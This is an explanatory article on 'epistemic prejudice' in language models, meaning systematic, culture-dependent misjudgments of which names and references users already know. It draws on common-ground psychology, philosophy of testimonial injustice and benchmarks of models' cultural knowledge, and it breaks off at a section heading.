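# Epistemic prejudice in large language models: how models misjudge what users from other cultures already know

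## How speakers judge what a listener already knows

Epistemic prejudice in a large language model is a systematic error in judging what users already know, one that varies with the culture they seem to come from. It can affect even ordinary requests. For example, a user in Chennai, in southern India, might ask a chatbot to summarise a long article that names Al Gore, the former US vice president, and M. S. Subbulakshmi, a celebrated singer of Carnatic music, the region's classical tradition. If this user grew up with Subbulakshmi's recordings and has never heard of Gore, a summary that mentions Gore without explanation can leave the user confused. Explaining who Subbulakshmi was takes up room and may strike the user as condescending, though a reader in Ohio might be happy with both choices.

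A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. When it writes the summary, its information about the user comes from the conversation and sometimes from notes the service has kept from earlier chats. For the user in Chennai, that may be only one line of English and the article, which don't show which names the user knows or even where the user lives. The model must still either explain who Gore is or leave him unexplained, so the summary will contain some assumption about the reader, even if no developer ever thought about it.

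An *entity* is a particular person, place, work, dish, institution or event that a text can name. *Familiarity* is whether a given user knows an entity well enough to follow a mention of it without explanation. This requires little knowledge, so someone who knows only that Al Gore was an American politician can follow most passing mentions of him. A *gloss* is a short explanation added to a mention, as in "Al Gore, a former US vice president". A *culture-specific item* is a word, name or reference that people from one culture usually understand and outsiders often do not. Culture-specificity describes populations, so it is only a rough guide to what one person knows. For example, plenty of people in Chennai know who Gore is, and some could not say who the singer M. S. Subbulakshmi was.

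### Common ground

People also have to judge what a listener knows whenever they talk, and the theory of how they do it rests on *common ground*, which is what two people in a conversation both know and take each other to know. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made the idea central to the study of meaning in the 1970s. On his account, speakers take some information for granted and try to add to it with each assertion. The psychologist Herbert Clark built a programme of experiments on the idea. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes common ground as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, and compares a conversation to a piano duet, in which the players must agree on the piece and keep time with each other.

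Mutual knowledge requires more than two people knowing the same thing. Clark and Marshall illustrate this in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981) with an imaginary pair, Ann and Bob. Ann asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, meaning *Monkey Business*. That morning they had both read in the paper that the Roxy was showing *A Day at the Races*, but only Ann saw the correction in the late edition. Bob will think of the wrong film, so Ann also needs to know that Bob knows which film is on. In another version, Bob has seen the correction too, and Ann has found this out, but Bob doesn't realise that she has seen it herself. He will assume that she has the old listing in mind and again pick the wrong film. Ann must therefore know that Bob knows that she knows. Clark and Marshall use further versions to show that no finite number of such conditions is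 enough. If Ann had to check them one at a time, she would never finish, yet people produce phrases like "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" in a few seconds.

Their answer is that people look for a single situation that supports the whole series at once. Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, set out the version that Clark later gave. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if there is some state of affairs *s* such that:

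1. everyone has the information that *s* holds;
2. *s* indicates to everyone that everyone has this information;
3. *s* indicates to everyone that *p*.

Two people sitting together as a dark cloud approaches meet all three conditions, with the cloud as *s* and the coming rain as *p*. Neither has to work out what the other thinks they are thinking.

Clark and Marshall sort the situations that give evidence of mutual knowledge. Physical presence gives the strongest evidence, since people who can both see a candle can point at it. Earlier talk gives somewhat weaker evidence. Once Ann has mentioned that she bought a candle, she can speak of "the candle". Neither helps with a name that comes up for the first time. According to Clark and Marshall, proper names depend on another source of mutual knowledge, membership of a community.

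### Inference from community membership

Members of a community know certain things and assume that the other members know them too. Clark and Marshall's main example is the community of educated Americans, who expect one another to know that George Washington was the first president and that Colorado is west of Pennsylvania. Once two strangers establish that they both belong, each can assume the other knows these things, even if they have never discussed them. Similarly, two regulars at Chennai's concert halls could mention Subbulakshmi to each other without explaining who she is.

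The inference depends on two assumptions, which Clark and Marshall call *community comembership* (we both belong) and *universality of knowledge* (everyone who belongs knows this). The first can fail because it is hard to say exactly who belongs to a community such as educated Americans. The second can also fail, and it is safer for some facts than for others. Ann can be surer that an educated American has heard of Washington than that they know Colorado is southwest of South Dakota.

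Ann also belongs to many communities at once. Clark and Marshall imagine her as a psychiatrist, a skier, a football fan, a Spanish speaker and a person of Scottish extraction, and she has to keep track of which facts each group shares. If she meets someone else of Scottish ancestry, she can't assume that they both know Freud's theory of neurosis. She judges membership from cues, such as an accent that suggests someone is American or the surname MacPherson, which suggests Scottish ancestry. A cue is more useful for judging what someone knows when members of that community have more knowledge in common. The surname may be excellent evidence of ancestry but almost no evidence of what the person has read.

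Clark and Marshall observe that people in conversation go to some trouble to let each other know which communities they belong to, so that later references will succeed. *Adjustment of speaker's referential expressions to an addressee's likely knowledge* (2015) reviews experiments in which speakers changed their wording for children, close friends and people with a foreign accent. It also gives two reasons for not explaining everything to everyone. Over-specific references take longer to produce, and they break the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

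Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus point out in *What's in a Name?* that a speaker who uses a proper name needs the listener to know the entity *by that name*. Someone can recognise a face, a song or a building and still not know its name.

### How well people estimate each other's knowledge

Isaacs and Clark (1987), in *References in conversations between experts and novices*, studied New Yorkers and outsiders describing the city's landmarks. Lau, Chiu and Hong (2001), in *I Know What You Know*, cite that work for the finding that speakers are more likely to use a place's proper name when they estimate that most people know it. The Chennai summary presents the same choice between a bare name and a description, which depends on an estimate of how many people know the name.

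In *Coordination of Knowledge in Communication*, Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss (1992) measured how accurately people estimate what others know. They showed Columbia University undergraduates pictures of 15 US public figures, including Woody Allen and George Bush. The students named each figure if they could and estimated what proportion of Columbia undergraduates could do so. The true proportions ran from 0 to 93 per cent, and the group's average estimates followed them closely, with a correlation of .95. Students who could not name a figure still estimated fairly well, with a correlation of .70, against .82 for students who could.

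People estimated well what others would know, but only partly adjusted their descriptions to match. In a second experiment, one student described each picture so that a partner could pick it out from the full set of 15. Descriptions got longer as the figures got more obscure, but the correlation was weak, at −.28. It reached −.66 when Fussell and Krauss used everyday objects such as kitchen utensils and tools. Speakers often gave the name and little else, however obscure the person. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, interpret these results to mean that speakers begin with a minimal description and rely on the partner's response to repair it. This is sensible when a puzzled partner can object at once, because the first guess does not have to be very good.

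Lau and colleagues, working in Hong Kong, studied how speakers describe landmarks to a listener who cannot respond. They used 30 landmarks, ten each from Hong Kong, Macau and New York. First, 98 undergraduates tried to name each landmark and estimated what percentage of their classmates would know it. A separate group then described the landmarks for a fellow student. The first group's estimates predicted both the length of these descriptions and how often they included the landmark's name. The estimates again tracked the true rates closely, with a correlation of .94, but they were too high. On average, 27 per cent of students identified a landmark, while the average estimate was 40 per cent. A correlation does not measure this kind of error, since estimates that were all exactly 13 points too high would still correlate perfectly with the true rates.

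The estimates also leaned towards what each student happened to know, as a selection of the landmarks makes plain.

| Landmark | Students who identified it | Average estimate by students who named it correctly | Average estimate by students who gave no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruins of St. Paul, Macau | 84.0% | 91.2% | 55.0% |
| Ocean Terminal, Hong Kong | 78.7% | 81.6% | 36.7% |
| Empire State Building, New York | 45.3% | 51.4% | 31.9% |
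| Government Palace, Macau | 18.7% | 58.6% | 28.5% |
| Guia Lighthouse, Macau | 12.0% | 51.1% | 28.7% |
| World Trade Center, New York (before September 2001) | 5.3% | 41.3% | 12.4% |

Students who knew an obscure landmark guessed that about half their classmates knew it too, when the real figure was closer to one in ten. Students who did not know a famous one badly underestimated how many others did. Fussell and Krauss had found the same bias at Columbia. In *How We Know—and Sometimes Misjudge—What Others Know* (1999), the psychologist Raymond Nickerson gathered a large body of evidence for it. He argued that people start from their own knowledge as a model of what others know, then adjust for what they learn about the particular person, usually by too little. This starting point is reasonable among people with similar backgrounds, because what one of them knows is decent evidence of what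 the others know.

That last condition held in both sets of experiments. The Columbia students judged other Columbia students, and the Hong Kong students judged their own classmates, even when the landmark was in Manhattan. No participant estimated what people in another culture know. A Columbia undergraduate guessing which American politicians a student in Chennai could name would have had much less information to work from, and the correlations of .94 and .95 don't show how accurate that guess would be.

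### What carries over to a language model

A model goes through the two steps that Clark and Marshall describe when it takes a cue in the conversation as a sign of where the user comes from, and then treats certain names as well known there. It can fail at either step, by placing the user in the wrong community or by misjudging what people in that community know. Clark and Marshall also note that the weaker the evidence, the stronger the assumptions a speaker must make to reach the same conclusion. A one-line request from a stranger is very weak evidence, so a model that infers from it what the user knows must make strong assumptions.

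A model cannot reason from comembership, because it has no community of its own. Ann can reason from "we are both educated Americans", but a model can at most use a generalisation about a group to which only the user belongs. Nickerson's starting point, one's own knowledge, also works poorly for a model. A person's knowledge resembles that of their peers, but a model trained on text from all over the world can identify Gore, Subbulakshmi and a great many people who are unknown in both Ohio and Chennai. If it assumed that users could identify everything it can, it would hardly ever add a gloss.

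Poelitz and colleagues doubt whether mutual knowledge makes sense as a goal between people and language models. They argue that a model can settle on the same descriptions as its user by repeating earlier wording, without any shared understanding. This doubt matters less for glosses than for joint work on a task, because a model can decide whether to explain Gore from a fair estimate of the user's familiarity with him, without meeting Ann's endless series of conditions.

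Earlier research on language-generating programs offers little help in estimating what a listener already knows. *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience* (2016) reports that researchers had tested such programs almost entirely on situations where the speaker and listener look at the same scene. It is easy to tell what both of them know in those situations.

The other large difference is feedback. In ordinary conversation, people stop to sort out a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes (Dingemanse et al., 2015, cited in Abbaschian, 2026, *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*). A text chat has no "uh-huh" or puzzled face. Users can type a question, and they can also reread an answer, which Poelitz and colleagues count as an advantage of text. But Corti and Gillespie (2016) found that people are less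 likely to try to sort out a misunderstanding when they know they are talking to an artificial agent, and models ask for clarification less often than people do.

Silence is then hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues simulated a population of agents who exchanged information and sometimes got no reply. When senders took silence for acceptance and had many items to choose from, common ground collapsed, and most agents ended up with unrelated ideas of what the others knew. The simulation models online exchange among people, with agents far simpler than real users, but a chatbot that treats every unqueried name as understood is in a similar position to those senders. A request for a single summary is also more like the Hong Kong experiment, where listeners could not reply, than the one at Columbia. If the summary doesn't explain who Gore is and the user in Chennai doesn't ask, nothing in the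 conversation corrects the chatbot's assumption that the user already knows.

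## What epistemic prejudice means

Epistemic prejudice has no settled definition, and no published study of language models appears to use the term for errors about what users know. The closest published terms cover other errors. A single mistake, such as a chatbot mentioning Al Gore without explaining who he is to a reader who has never heard of him, doesn't show epistemic prejudice.

*Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) defines *epistemic bias* as a distortion in how a model represents knowledge, such as giving too much weight to the dominant scientific schools of the Global North. In *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, Kraft and Soulier (2024) criticize Wikipedia and Wikidata, which developers use to supply models with facts, on similar grounds. Both works are about what a model or a database contains. A model could describe M. S. Subbulakshmi's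 career accurately and still misjudge who has heard of her.

The closest term to epistemic prejudice is "misplaced epistemic entitlement", which Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use to describe social bias in *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement*. It means reasoning from an assumption about a group as if the assumption needed no support, although evidence could overturn it. They took 2,457 biased statements and asked eight models what kind of person would find each one acceptable, or unacceptable. The prompts gave no information about this person, so the correct answer was always "Unknown". Models named demographic traits anyway, and did so more for statements about some groups than about others. In this experiment the models inferred a person's group from an opinion, whereas a model that judges familiarity infers what a person knows from their group.

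Epistemic prejudice is therefore only a working term, and the error it names can go in either direction. *Over-attribution* is assuming that a user knows something they do not, and *under-attribution* is assuming that a user does not know something they do. The summary for the reader in Chennai over-attributed knowledge of Gore and under-attributed knowledge of Subbulakshmi.

### Testing the definition

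The working definition has three conditions: the model is wrong about what users know, it is wrong systematically, and the error depends on the users' presumed culture. Dropping any one condition would make the definition cover cases that seem to be something else.

A model that treats users differently because of their presumed culture is not necessarily showing epistemic prejudice. Suppose it consistently explains Gore to readers in Chennai and Subbulakshmi to readers in Ohio, and nearly all of them need the explanation. The model has then simply adapted its answers well. To show prejudice, someone also has to find out what the readers already knew.

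Now suppose the errors are not systematic. The model explains Gore to one user in Chennai who knows him but not to another who doesn't, and over many users the mistakes balance out. Even a model with perfect information about the group would make some mistakes of this kind. If 60 of every 100 users know Gore and nothing distinguishes them from the other 40, any policy that treats all 100 alike will be wrong about at least 40.

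Without the link to culture, the definition would cover a model that overestimates everybody's knowledge of enzymes, and one that wrongly assumes older users have never heard of a famous rapper. The second may well be prejudiced, but about age rather than culture.

The word "presumed" also matters because the error depends on the culture the model assumes the user has, not on the user's actual culture. The model may assume a culture by default, without any cue from the user. For example, if it writes for every user as though they were American, it will mostly misjudge users from elsewhere, such as Chennai. An experiment that changed only the user's name would miss this error because the model's answers would stay the same. Comparing the model's estimates of what users know with what they actually know would reveal it.

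### Measuring the error

For a given user and entity, let K be 1 if the user knows the entity and 0 if not. Let q be the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the user knows it. The signed error for a group of users is

signed error = average of (q − K)

taken over the users and the entities. A positive result means over-attribution and a negative one under-attribution. The average of K is simply the share of cases in which users know the entity, so the signed error is the model's average estimate minus the true share.

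The numbers in this table are invented to show how the measure works.

| Users | Entities | True share who know them | Model's average estimate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | Indian | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Indian | American | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| US | American | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| US | Indian | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |

With equal numbers of Indian and American entities, the mean error is −0.25 for Indian users and +0.035 for US users. This imaginary model is nearly right about what US users know but substantially underestimates what Indian users know, even about Indian subjects. The Chennai summary had the opposite error, taking too much knowledge of Gore for granted.

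The Chennai pattern shows why the signed error is not enough on its own. Suppose the model's estimates for Indian users were 0.60 for Indian entities and 0.90 for American ones, giving errors of −0.30 and +0.30. The average error would be zero, so a researcher who looked only at that would conclude that the model judged Indian users fairly, when it was treating them rather like Americans. Averaging the absolute errors instead gives 0.30, which reveals the misjudgment.

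The absolute value has to be taken after averaging the errors within each kind of entity. If 60 per cent of users know Gore and the model gives every user a 0.60 probability of knowing him, its estimate is exactly right for the group. But it is off by 0.40 for each user who knows him and by 0.60 for each who doesn't, so the average absolute error is 0.48. Those errors reflect uncertainty about individuals, and counting them as prejudice would penalise even estimates that are right for the group.

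A large error may also have no visible effect. Suppose the model in the table adds a gloss whenever its estimate falls below 0.80. For Indian users and Indian entities, the correct estimate of 0.90 would produce no gloss, but the model estimates 0.70 and adds one, so these users read explanations they don't need. For American entities, the model estimates 0.30 instead of the correct 0.60, but both figures produce a gloss. This error is larger, but it doesn't change the output, so an experiment that only counted glosses would not detect it.

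Researchers can ask a model for something like q directly. *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) prompts models to rate how common or familiar an item is in each country, from 0.00 to 1.00. The model gives this estimate about a population when asked, but may not rely on the same number when it writes a summary for one person.

The groups in such a table may also be too broad. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked people in five regions of India about everyday customs and found that all five regions agreed on only 39.4 per cent of the questions. Familiarity with names may not vary as much as customs do, but if it does, a single share for "Indian users" could be wrong for Chennai even if it is right for India as a whole. Errors about two regions could then cancel out, just as errors about Indian and American entities can.

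*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) represents several kinds of epistemic injustice as one-directional shortfalls, each the gap between what someone should have received and what they got. Under-attribution fits this form easily, as a shortfall in the knowledge the model credits to the user. Over-attribution credits the user with too much knowledge, so the shortfall is in the explanation they receive. A signed error can measure both on one scale because they have opposite signs.

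### Whether the user is wronged as a knower

These measures show how far off a model is, but not whether the user has suffered an injustice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) gave the best-known account of how prejudice can wrong people in matters of knowledge. A *testimonial injustice* occurs when a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Fricker's main example is the trial of Tom Robinson, a Black man accused of rape, in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. The evidence shows that his disabled left arm could not have caused the woman's injuries, yet the all-white jury does not believe him. The jurors' *identity prejudice*, a prejudice about people based on their social identity, wrongs him as someone with knowledge to give.

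Fricker's central case doesn't fit a user who asks for a summary, because the user offers no testimony for the chatbot to disbelieve. It would fit better if the user wrote "I know who Subbulakshmi is, leave her out" and the chatbot explained who she was anyway because it took the user for an American.

Fricker also treats the two directions of error differently. Giving a speaker too little credibility can wrong them, while giving them too much is usually to their advantage and, even when it isn't, does not insult them as a knower. For example, an overworked family doctor whose patients expect specialist answers is burdened by their confidence but hardly disrespected. For someone reading a summary, however, being overestimated is often the more serious problem. The user in Chennai may take no offence at an unexplained mention of Gore and still be unable to follow the paragraph.

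Christopher Hookway, another philosopher, responded to Fricker in 2010 by pointing out that people can take part in inquiry without telling anyone anything. In his example, a student asks a question to contribute to a discussion, but the teacher either treats it as a mere request for information or doesn't take it seriously. The teacher has failed to treat the student as a participant, even though the student asserted nothing that could be disbelieved. Fricker later accepted that testimonial injustice could extend to such questions.

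This is closer to the position of a chatbot user. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) draws on Hookway's work to describe people who consult language models, and notes that an inquirer sometimes wants deep understanding of a subject and sometimes only basic familiarity. In either case, a summary written for someone with different knowledge hinders the inquiry. Hookway's account still has to be extended somewhat to cover chatbots, because the teacher takes the student's question too lightly, whereas a chatbot may take the request seriously but answer it for the wrong reader.

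Space in a summary is limited, so over-attribution might be easier to understand as unfair distribution. Fricker rejects that description for credibility because credibility is not scarce and people don't normally compete for it. But if a user asks for a 150-word summary, every word about Subbulakshmi leaves one fewer for Gore. A model that regularly uses those words well for readers in Ohio and badly for readers in Chennai gives the Chennai readers less of something useful, whether or not it insults anybody.

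In Fricker's work, an injustice is "systematic" when it comes from a prejudice that follows a person through many parts of life, such as work, education and the courts. Fricker contrasts this with a panel of journal referees' prejudice against one research method, which may have effects only within science. In the definition of epistemic prejudice, "systematic" means only that the errors don't average out. A model's errors about famous singers could be systematic in this statistical sense without being connected to any other disadvantage.

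### May a true average be applied to one person?

So far the model has been wrong about the group. A harder dispute begins when it is right. If 60 per cent of Indian users really do know Gore, may a model use that figure for the particular user in Chennai? The argument that it may runs as follows:

1. A model writing for a user has to act on some estimate of what the user knows.
2. That estimate should follow the evidence the model has.
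3. The user's likely culture is evidence, because people in different cultures tend to know different names.
4. If the model has no other relevant evidence, the share of people in that culture who know a name is the best estimate for this user.

The model should therefore set q at 0.60 for Gore.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from how badly a model that ignores culture would do for users outside the majority. Suppose that nine in ten users in the invented example are American. A model that gave everyone the average for all users would put familiarity at 0.18 for Indian entities and 0.87 for American ones, close to the figures for US users alone. Its errors for US users would be only +0.08 and −0.03. For Indian users they would be −0.72 and +0.27, about twice as large on average as the errors in the table.

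Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026) defend the use of knowledge about groups on similar grounds in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*. They argue that a system that ignores identity still relies on assumptions about people, which are hidden in its defaults. When they interviewed chatbots, versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 at first resisted discussing social identity and insisted on treating each person as a unique individual. Dunivin and colleagues want models to use group tendencies as context that the user can correct. This supports using culture as evidence of what a user knows, but not treating it as conclusive.

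Critics can object that the average is rarely the best estimate, because a model usually knows something else about the user. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner argues similarly about racist beliefs in Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020). Gardiner thinks such beliefs are irrational because the evidence doesn't support them or because the believer reasons badly about statistics, and that no separate moral rule is needed to condemn them. In the Chennai case, the user has pasted in a long English article that mentions an American politician. People who do that are unlikely to be a random sample of Indians, so 60 per cent may be too low for them. Jessie Munton, a philosopher at Cambridge, discusses a related problem in Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, which is how accurate statistics about a group can mislead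 people who apply them to new situations. For example, an accurate survey of Indian university students might still reveal little about who uses a chatbot.

Rima Basu's *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* challenges the claim that estimates should follow the evidence alone. Basu imagines a waiter called Spencer, who cites studies showing that Black diners in the United States tip less on average than white diners, and concludes that the Black diner at his table will tip badly. Basu grants, for the sake of argument, that Spencer has read the statistics correctly and bears no ill will. But Basu argues that Spencer still wrongs the diner by believing this, because moral norms apply to beliefs as well as to actions. The argument relies on the intuition that Spencer does something wrong, so readers who don't share it have less reason to accept the conclusion.

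*There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing* argues that a belief in itself never wrongs anyone, and tries to explain away the examples that suggest otherwise. Basu considers a more moderate opponent, who says that Spencer does nothing wrong until he gives the diner worse service. This part of the dispute makes little practical difference for glosses, since a model's estimate of what a user knows affects the user only through what the model writes.

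The content of the estimate matters more. Tipping badly is discreditable, and the belief that Black diners do it belongs to a long history of racism. Someone in Chennai has no reason to be ashamed of not having heard of a former US vice president. But a model that explained to a Nigerian engineer what Harvard is would be closer to Spencer's case, because the engineer could reasonably be insulted by the suggestion that they didn't know. Basu's reply therefore applies most strongly to under-attribution that matches a demeaning stereotype, and only weakly to a guess about whether a user has heard of Gore.

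Sarah Moss objects instead to the step from the group to the person. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Moss proposes a "rule of consideration": when forming a belief about a person, one should often keep in mind that the person may be an exception to the statistics. If that possibility is relevant and the believer can't rule it out, the believer doesn't know the conclusion, however high the odds. Gendler discusses a familiar example from the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995. The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner there the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. The other Black men in the club were uniformed attendants, so the odds favoured her assumption, but it still insulted Franklin.

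An estimate of 0.60 does not automatically satisfy Moss's rule, even though it explicitly allows for the 40 per cent who don't know Gore. On Moss's theory, a belief about what is *probable* can also amount to knowledge or fall short of it. The finished summary also doesn't reflect the 40 per cent, whether or not it explains who Gore is.

Mothilal and colleagues call it a hasty generalisation to infer something about an individual from a pattern in a group. Their experiment let the model answer "Unknown", but a model writing a summary has no equivalent option unless it stops to ask the user. The case for using the group average is therefore stronger for summaries than in their experiment. The critics give good reasons to look for further evidence, avoid demeaning guesses and drop the estimate as soon as the user contradicts it, but they don't offer a better estimate when the model knows only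 the user's culture.

### Migrants, specialists and misleading names

Some users fit no group's average. For someone who grew up in Chennai and has lived in Ohio for twenty years, a model that averaged the invented Indian and US figures would estimate familiarity at 0.50 for Indian entities and 0.75 for American ones. But people don't forget Subbulakshmi when they learn about Gore. If this user had the full exposure of both groups, and the two were independent, the chance of knowing an Indian entity through at least one of them would be 1 − (0.10 × 0.90), or 0.91. For an American entity it would be 1 − (0.40 × 0.10), or 0.96. Someone who left India at age four would have much less of the Indian exposure, and a model can't tell from a name or phone number how old a person was when they moved.

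Specialists pose a different problem, because the model may be right about their culture and still give it too much weight. A historian in Chennai who studies American environmental policy knows far more about Gore than most people in Ohio do. Like Clark and Marshall's Ann, this historian belongs to several communities, and profession is much better evidence of what the historian knows than country is. The problem may be widespread. According to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Western-trained models systematically misjudge people who don't fit their defaults, such as English-fluent professionals in Nigeria and Pakistan. That claim is about guessing who users are, though, and a model can get someone's identity wrong without misjudging what they know.

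When a user's name is misleading, the model makes its mistake earlier, when it infers the user's culture. Suppose a user called Lakshmi was born in Ohio, has never been to India and knows what her neighbours know. The model in the table takes her for an Indian user and estimates her familiarity at 0.70 for Indian entities and 0.30 for American ones. If her true figures are the US ones, 0.10 and 0.90, the errors are +0.60 and −0.60. The signed average would be zero, which hides both errors, even though she may be the worst-served user in the example.

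Fricker describes a case that looks similar. An ethicist finds an academic's name on a list of medical staff, so when they meet she assumes he is a medic and gives his views on ethics too little weight. He is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker calls this an innocent error, not a testimonial injustice. A single mistaken guess about someone named Lakshmi might be just as innocent. But if a model makes the same mistake about almost every American with an Indian name, the errors form a pattern that depends on presumed culture, and the definition of epistemic prejudice covers that pattern whether or not anyone is to blame.

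### Can a system without attitudes be prejudiced?

In ordinary speech, prejudice suggests hostility, or at least a closed mind. *On Prejudice* (Vinten, 2025) traces the standard account to psychologist Gordon Allport, who held that a mistaken prejudgement becomes a prejudice only if new knowledge fails to reverse it. Philosophers often illustrate this with Solomon, a boy from an isolated farming community who believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thinking. Everything he has seen and heard supports the belief, so at first it is an honest mistake. It becomes a prejudice if he keeps it after studying alongside able women at university.

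Endre Begby rejects the standard account and defines a prejudice as a negatively charged stereotype about a group, however someone came to hold it. He argues that Solomon could reasonably keep his belief for a while even at university, because generalisations such as "ducks lay eggs" survive many exceptions, in this case the majority of ducks. Vinten defends the standard account against Begby.

"Prejudice" in "epistemic prejudice" is closer to the word's older, neutral sense of a judgement made in advance than to Begby's or Allport's definition. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer used the word in this older sense, for the prejudgements that all understanding starts from. Begby's definition requires prejudice to be negative, which would exclude the assumption that people in Chennai know a great singer. Allport's requires resistance to evidence, which the working definition doesn't mention.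 Readers who take the word as an accusation will find it too strong for some of the errors it covers.

Whether a model could hold a prejudice in the fuller sense depends partly on whether it holds beliefs. Mothilal and colleagues say that language models do not literally hold beliefs, but that training can leave them with the equivalent of a biased assumption. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) takes the idea of AI belief more seriously and discusses testimonial injustice as part of the ethics of such belief. The signed error doesn't depend on which view is right, because it requires only an estimate, which researchers can ask the model for or infer from its answers.

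The question matters more for blame, because Fricker says that a testimonial injustice requires something ethically bad in the hearer's judgement, which a program without attitudes may lack. Yet she also says that social power can work through a whole system with no particular person exercising it, so an injustice may not need a culprit. Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief* goes further, and argues that whether discrimination has wronged someone depends on that person's rights, and that victims shouldn't also have to prove that the people responsible were bad or ought to have known better. On that view, a user could have a complaint about how a chatbot treated them even if nobody who built it meant any harm.

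One can still apply Allport's test to a model's behaviour. A user in Chennai might write, "I've never heard of Al Gore, and I don't follow American politics." If the chatbot then mentions three more American senators without explaining who they are, it has failed to revise its estimate as Allport meant. If it explains them, it has passed, at least for that user. Once Solomon had changed his mind, he would not have to start again with every woman he met, but a conversation does not normally change the model itself, so the next person in Chennai who asks for a summary may meet the same assumption.

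## How it differs from gaps and biases in what the model itself knows

A chatbot that leaves Al Gore unexplained for a reader in Chennai could have gone wrong in several places. For the summary to suit its reader, the model has to manage four steps:

1. It knows the entity. If it confuses M. S. Subbulakshmi with another singer, its gloss will be wrong for every reader.
2. It infers the user's culture. The request is in English, so the model may take the reader in Chennai for an American.
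3. It estimates the user's familiarity. A model could place the reader in Chennai correctly and still assume that nearly everyone there has heard of Gore.
4. It acts on the estimate. If someone asked, the model might answer that this reader probably doesn't know Gore, yet its summary mentions him without explanation.

Any of these can fail while the others succeed, and different failures can produce the same summary. To find the cause, researchers have to test the model separately on the entity, the user's culture and the user's familiarity with the entity. Two mistakes can also cancel out. A model that mistakes the Chennai reader for an American and underestimates how many Americans know Gore will accidentally give this reader a useful explanation of who he is.

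*Stored-knowledge bias* means that a model knows more about some cultures than others, or knows about them more accurately. Epistemic prejudice is an error in estimating what the user knows, and a model can have either problem without the other. In people, too, knowing something is partly separate from estimating whether others know it. The Columbia students, for example, judged how famous figures were even when they could not name them.

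### How much models know about different cultures

Most research on culture and language models measures what the models themselves know. Recent models seem to know the most famous names from almost everywhere. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, 6,689 questions about the 54 African countries. It answered 95.8 per cent correctly on culture and 97.7 per cent on politics, but only 26.0 per cent on official statistics such as fertility rates. They also asked eight models the same 100 statistical questions about three countries. In English, the models averaged 49 to 50 per cent correct for the United Kingdom and the United States and 20 per cent for Nigeria.

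That is a large gap, but a gloss rarely requires statistics such as fertility rates. A chatbot could get most Nigerian statistics wrong and still explain well who a Nigerian president was. The culture and politics questions are closer to what a gloss requires, but there were only about a dozen of each per country, so they probably covered the best-known subjects.

Models do worse on subjects that are well known only locally. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from exams, in 91 languages. They separated widely documented facts about a region from those found mainly in local sources, such as facts about traditional instruments and local historical figures. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly in the original languages.

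| Model | Widely documented regional facts | Knowledge found mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.4 | 62.5 |

GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into these categories, partly by judging whether English reference works cover the fact. Human raters agreed with its labels on 76 per cent of a sample, so the boundary is rough. Still, all the other models Romanou and colleagues tested, including the open ones, also did worse on the local material. If the article from Chennai names a minor Tamil poet, the model may well be unable to explain accurately who the poet is, whatever it assumes the reader knows.

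Gaps in what models know can appear even within one language. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) tested models in Spanish on questions about Latin American and Spanish culture. GPT-4.1-mini answered 81.5 per cent correctly for Latin America and 88.0 per cent for Spain, and every other model they tested also did better on Spain. Karmim and colleagues call this unevenness epistemic injustice. Their complaint, that models are less reliable about some places, would hold even if the models judged every reader's knowledge perfectly.

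*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reports an older experiment that found a less clear-cut pattern. Its test, XNationQA, has 49,280 questions about 1,760 entities from nine countries, with four wordings per entity in each of seven languages. The questions cover the years when wars began, leaders' birth years, and the locations of national parks and UNESCO sites. The eight main models tested date mostly from 2023 and 2024.

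Accuracy depended heavily on the language of the question. GPT-4 located 97 per cent of the national parks when asked in English and 60 per cent when asked in Chinese. But the models did not consistently know more about Western countries. GPT-4 got nearly 80 per cent right for each of the United States, China and India, and some models did better on India, China and Japan than on Germany or Spain. XNationQA includes no country in Africa or South America, so it leaves out many of the places where later tests found the largest gaps.

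### A guessing game and a test in two languages

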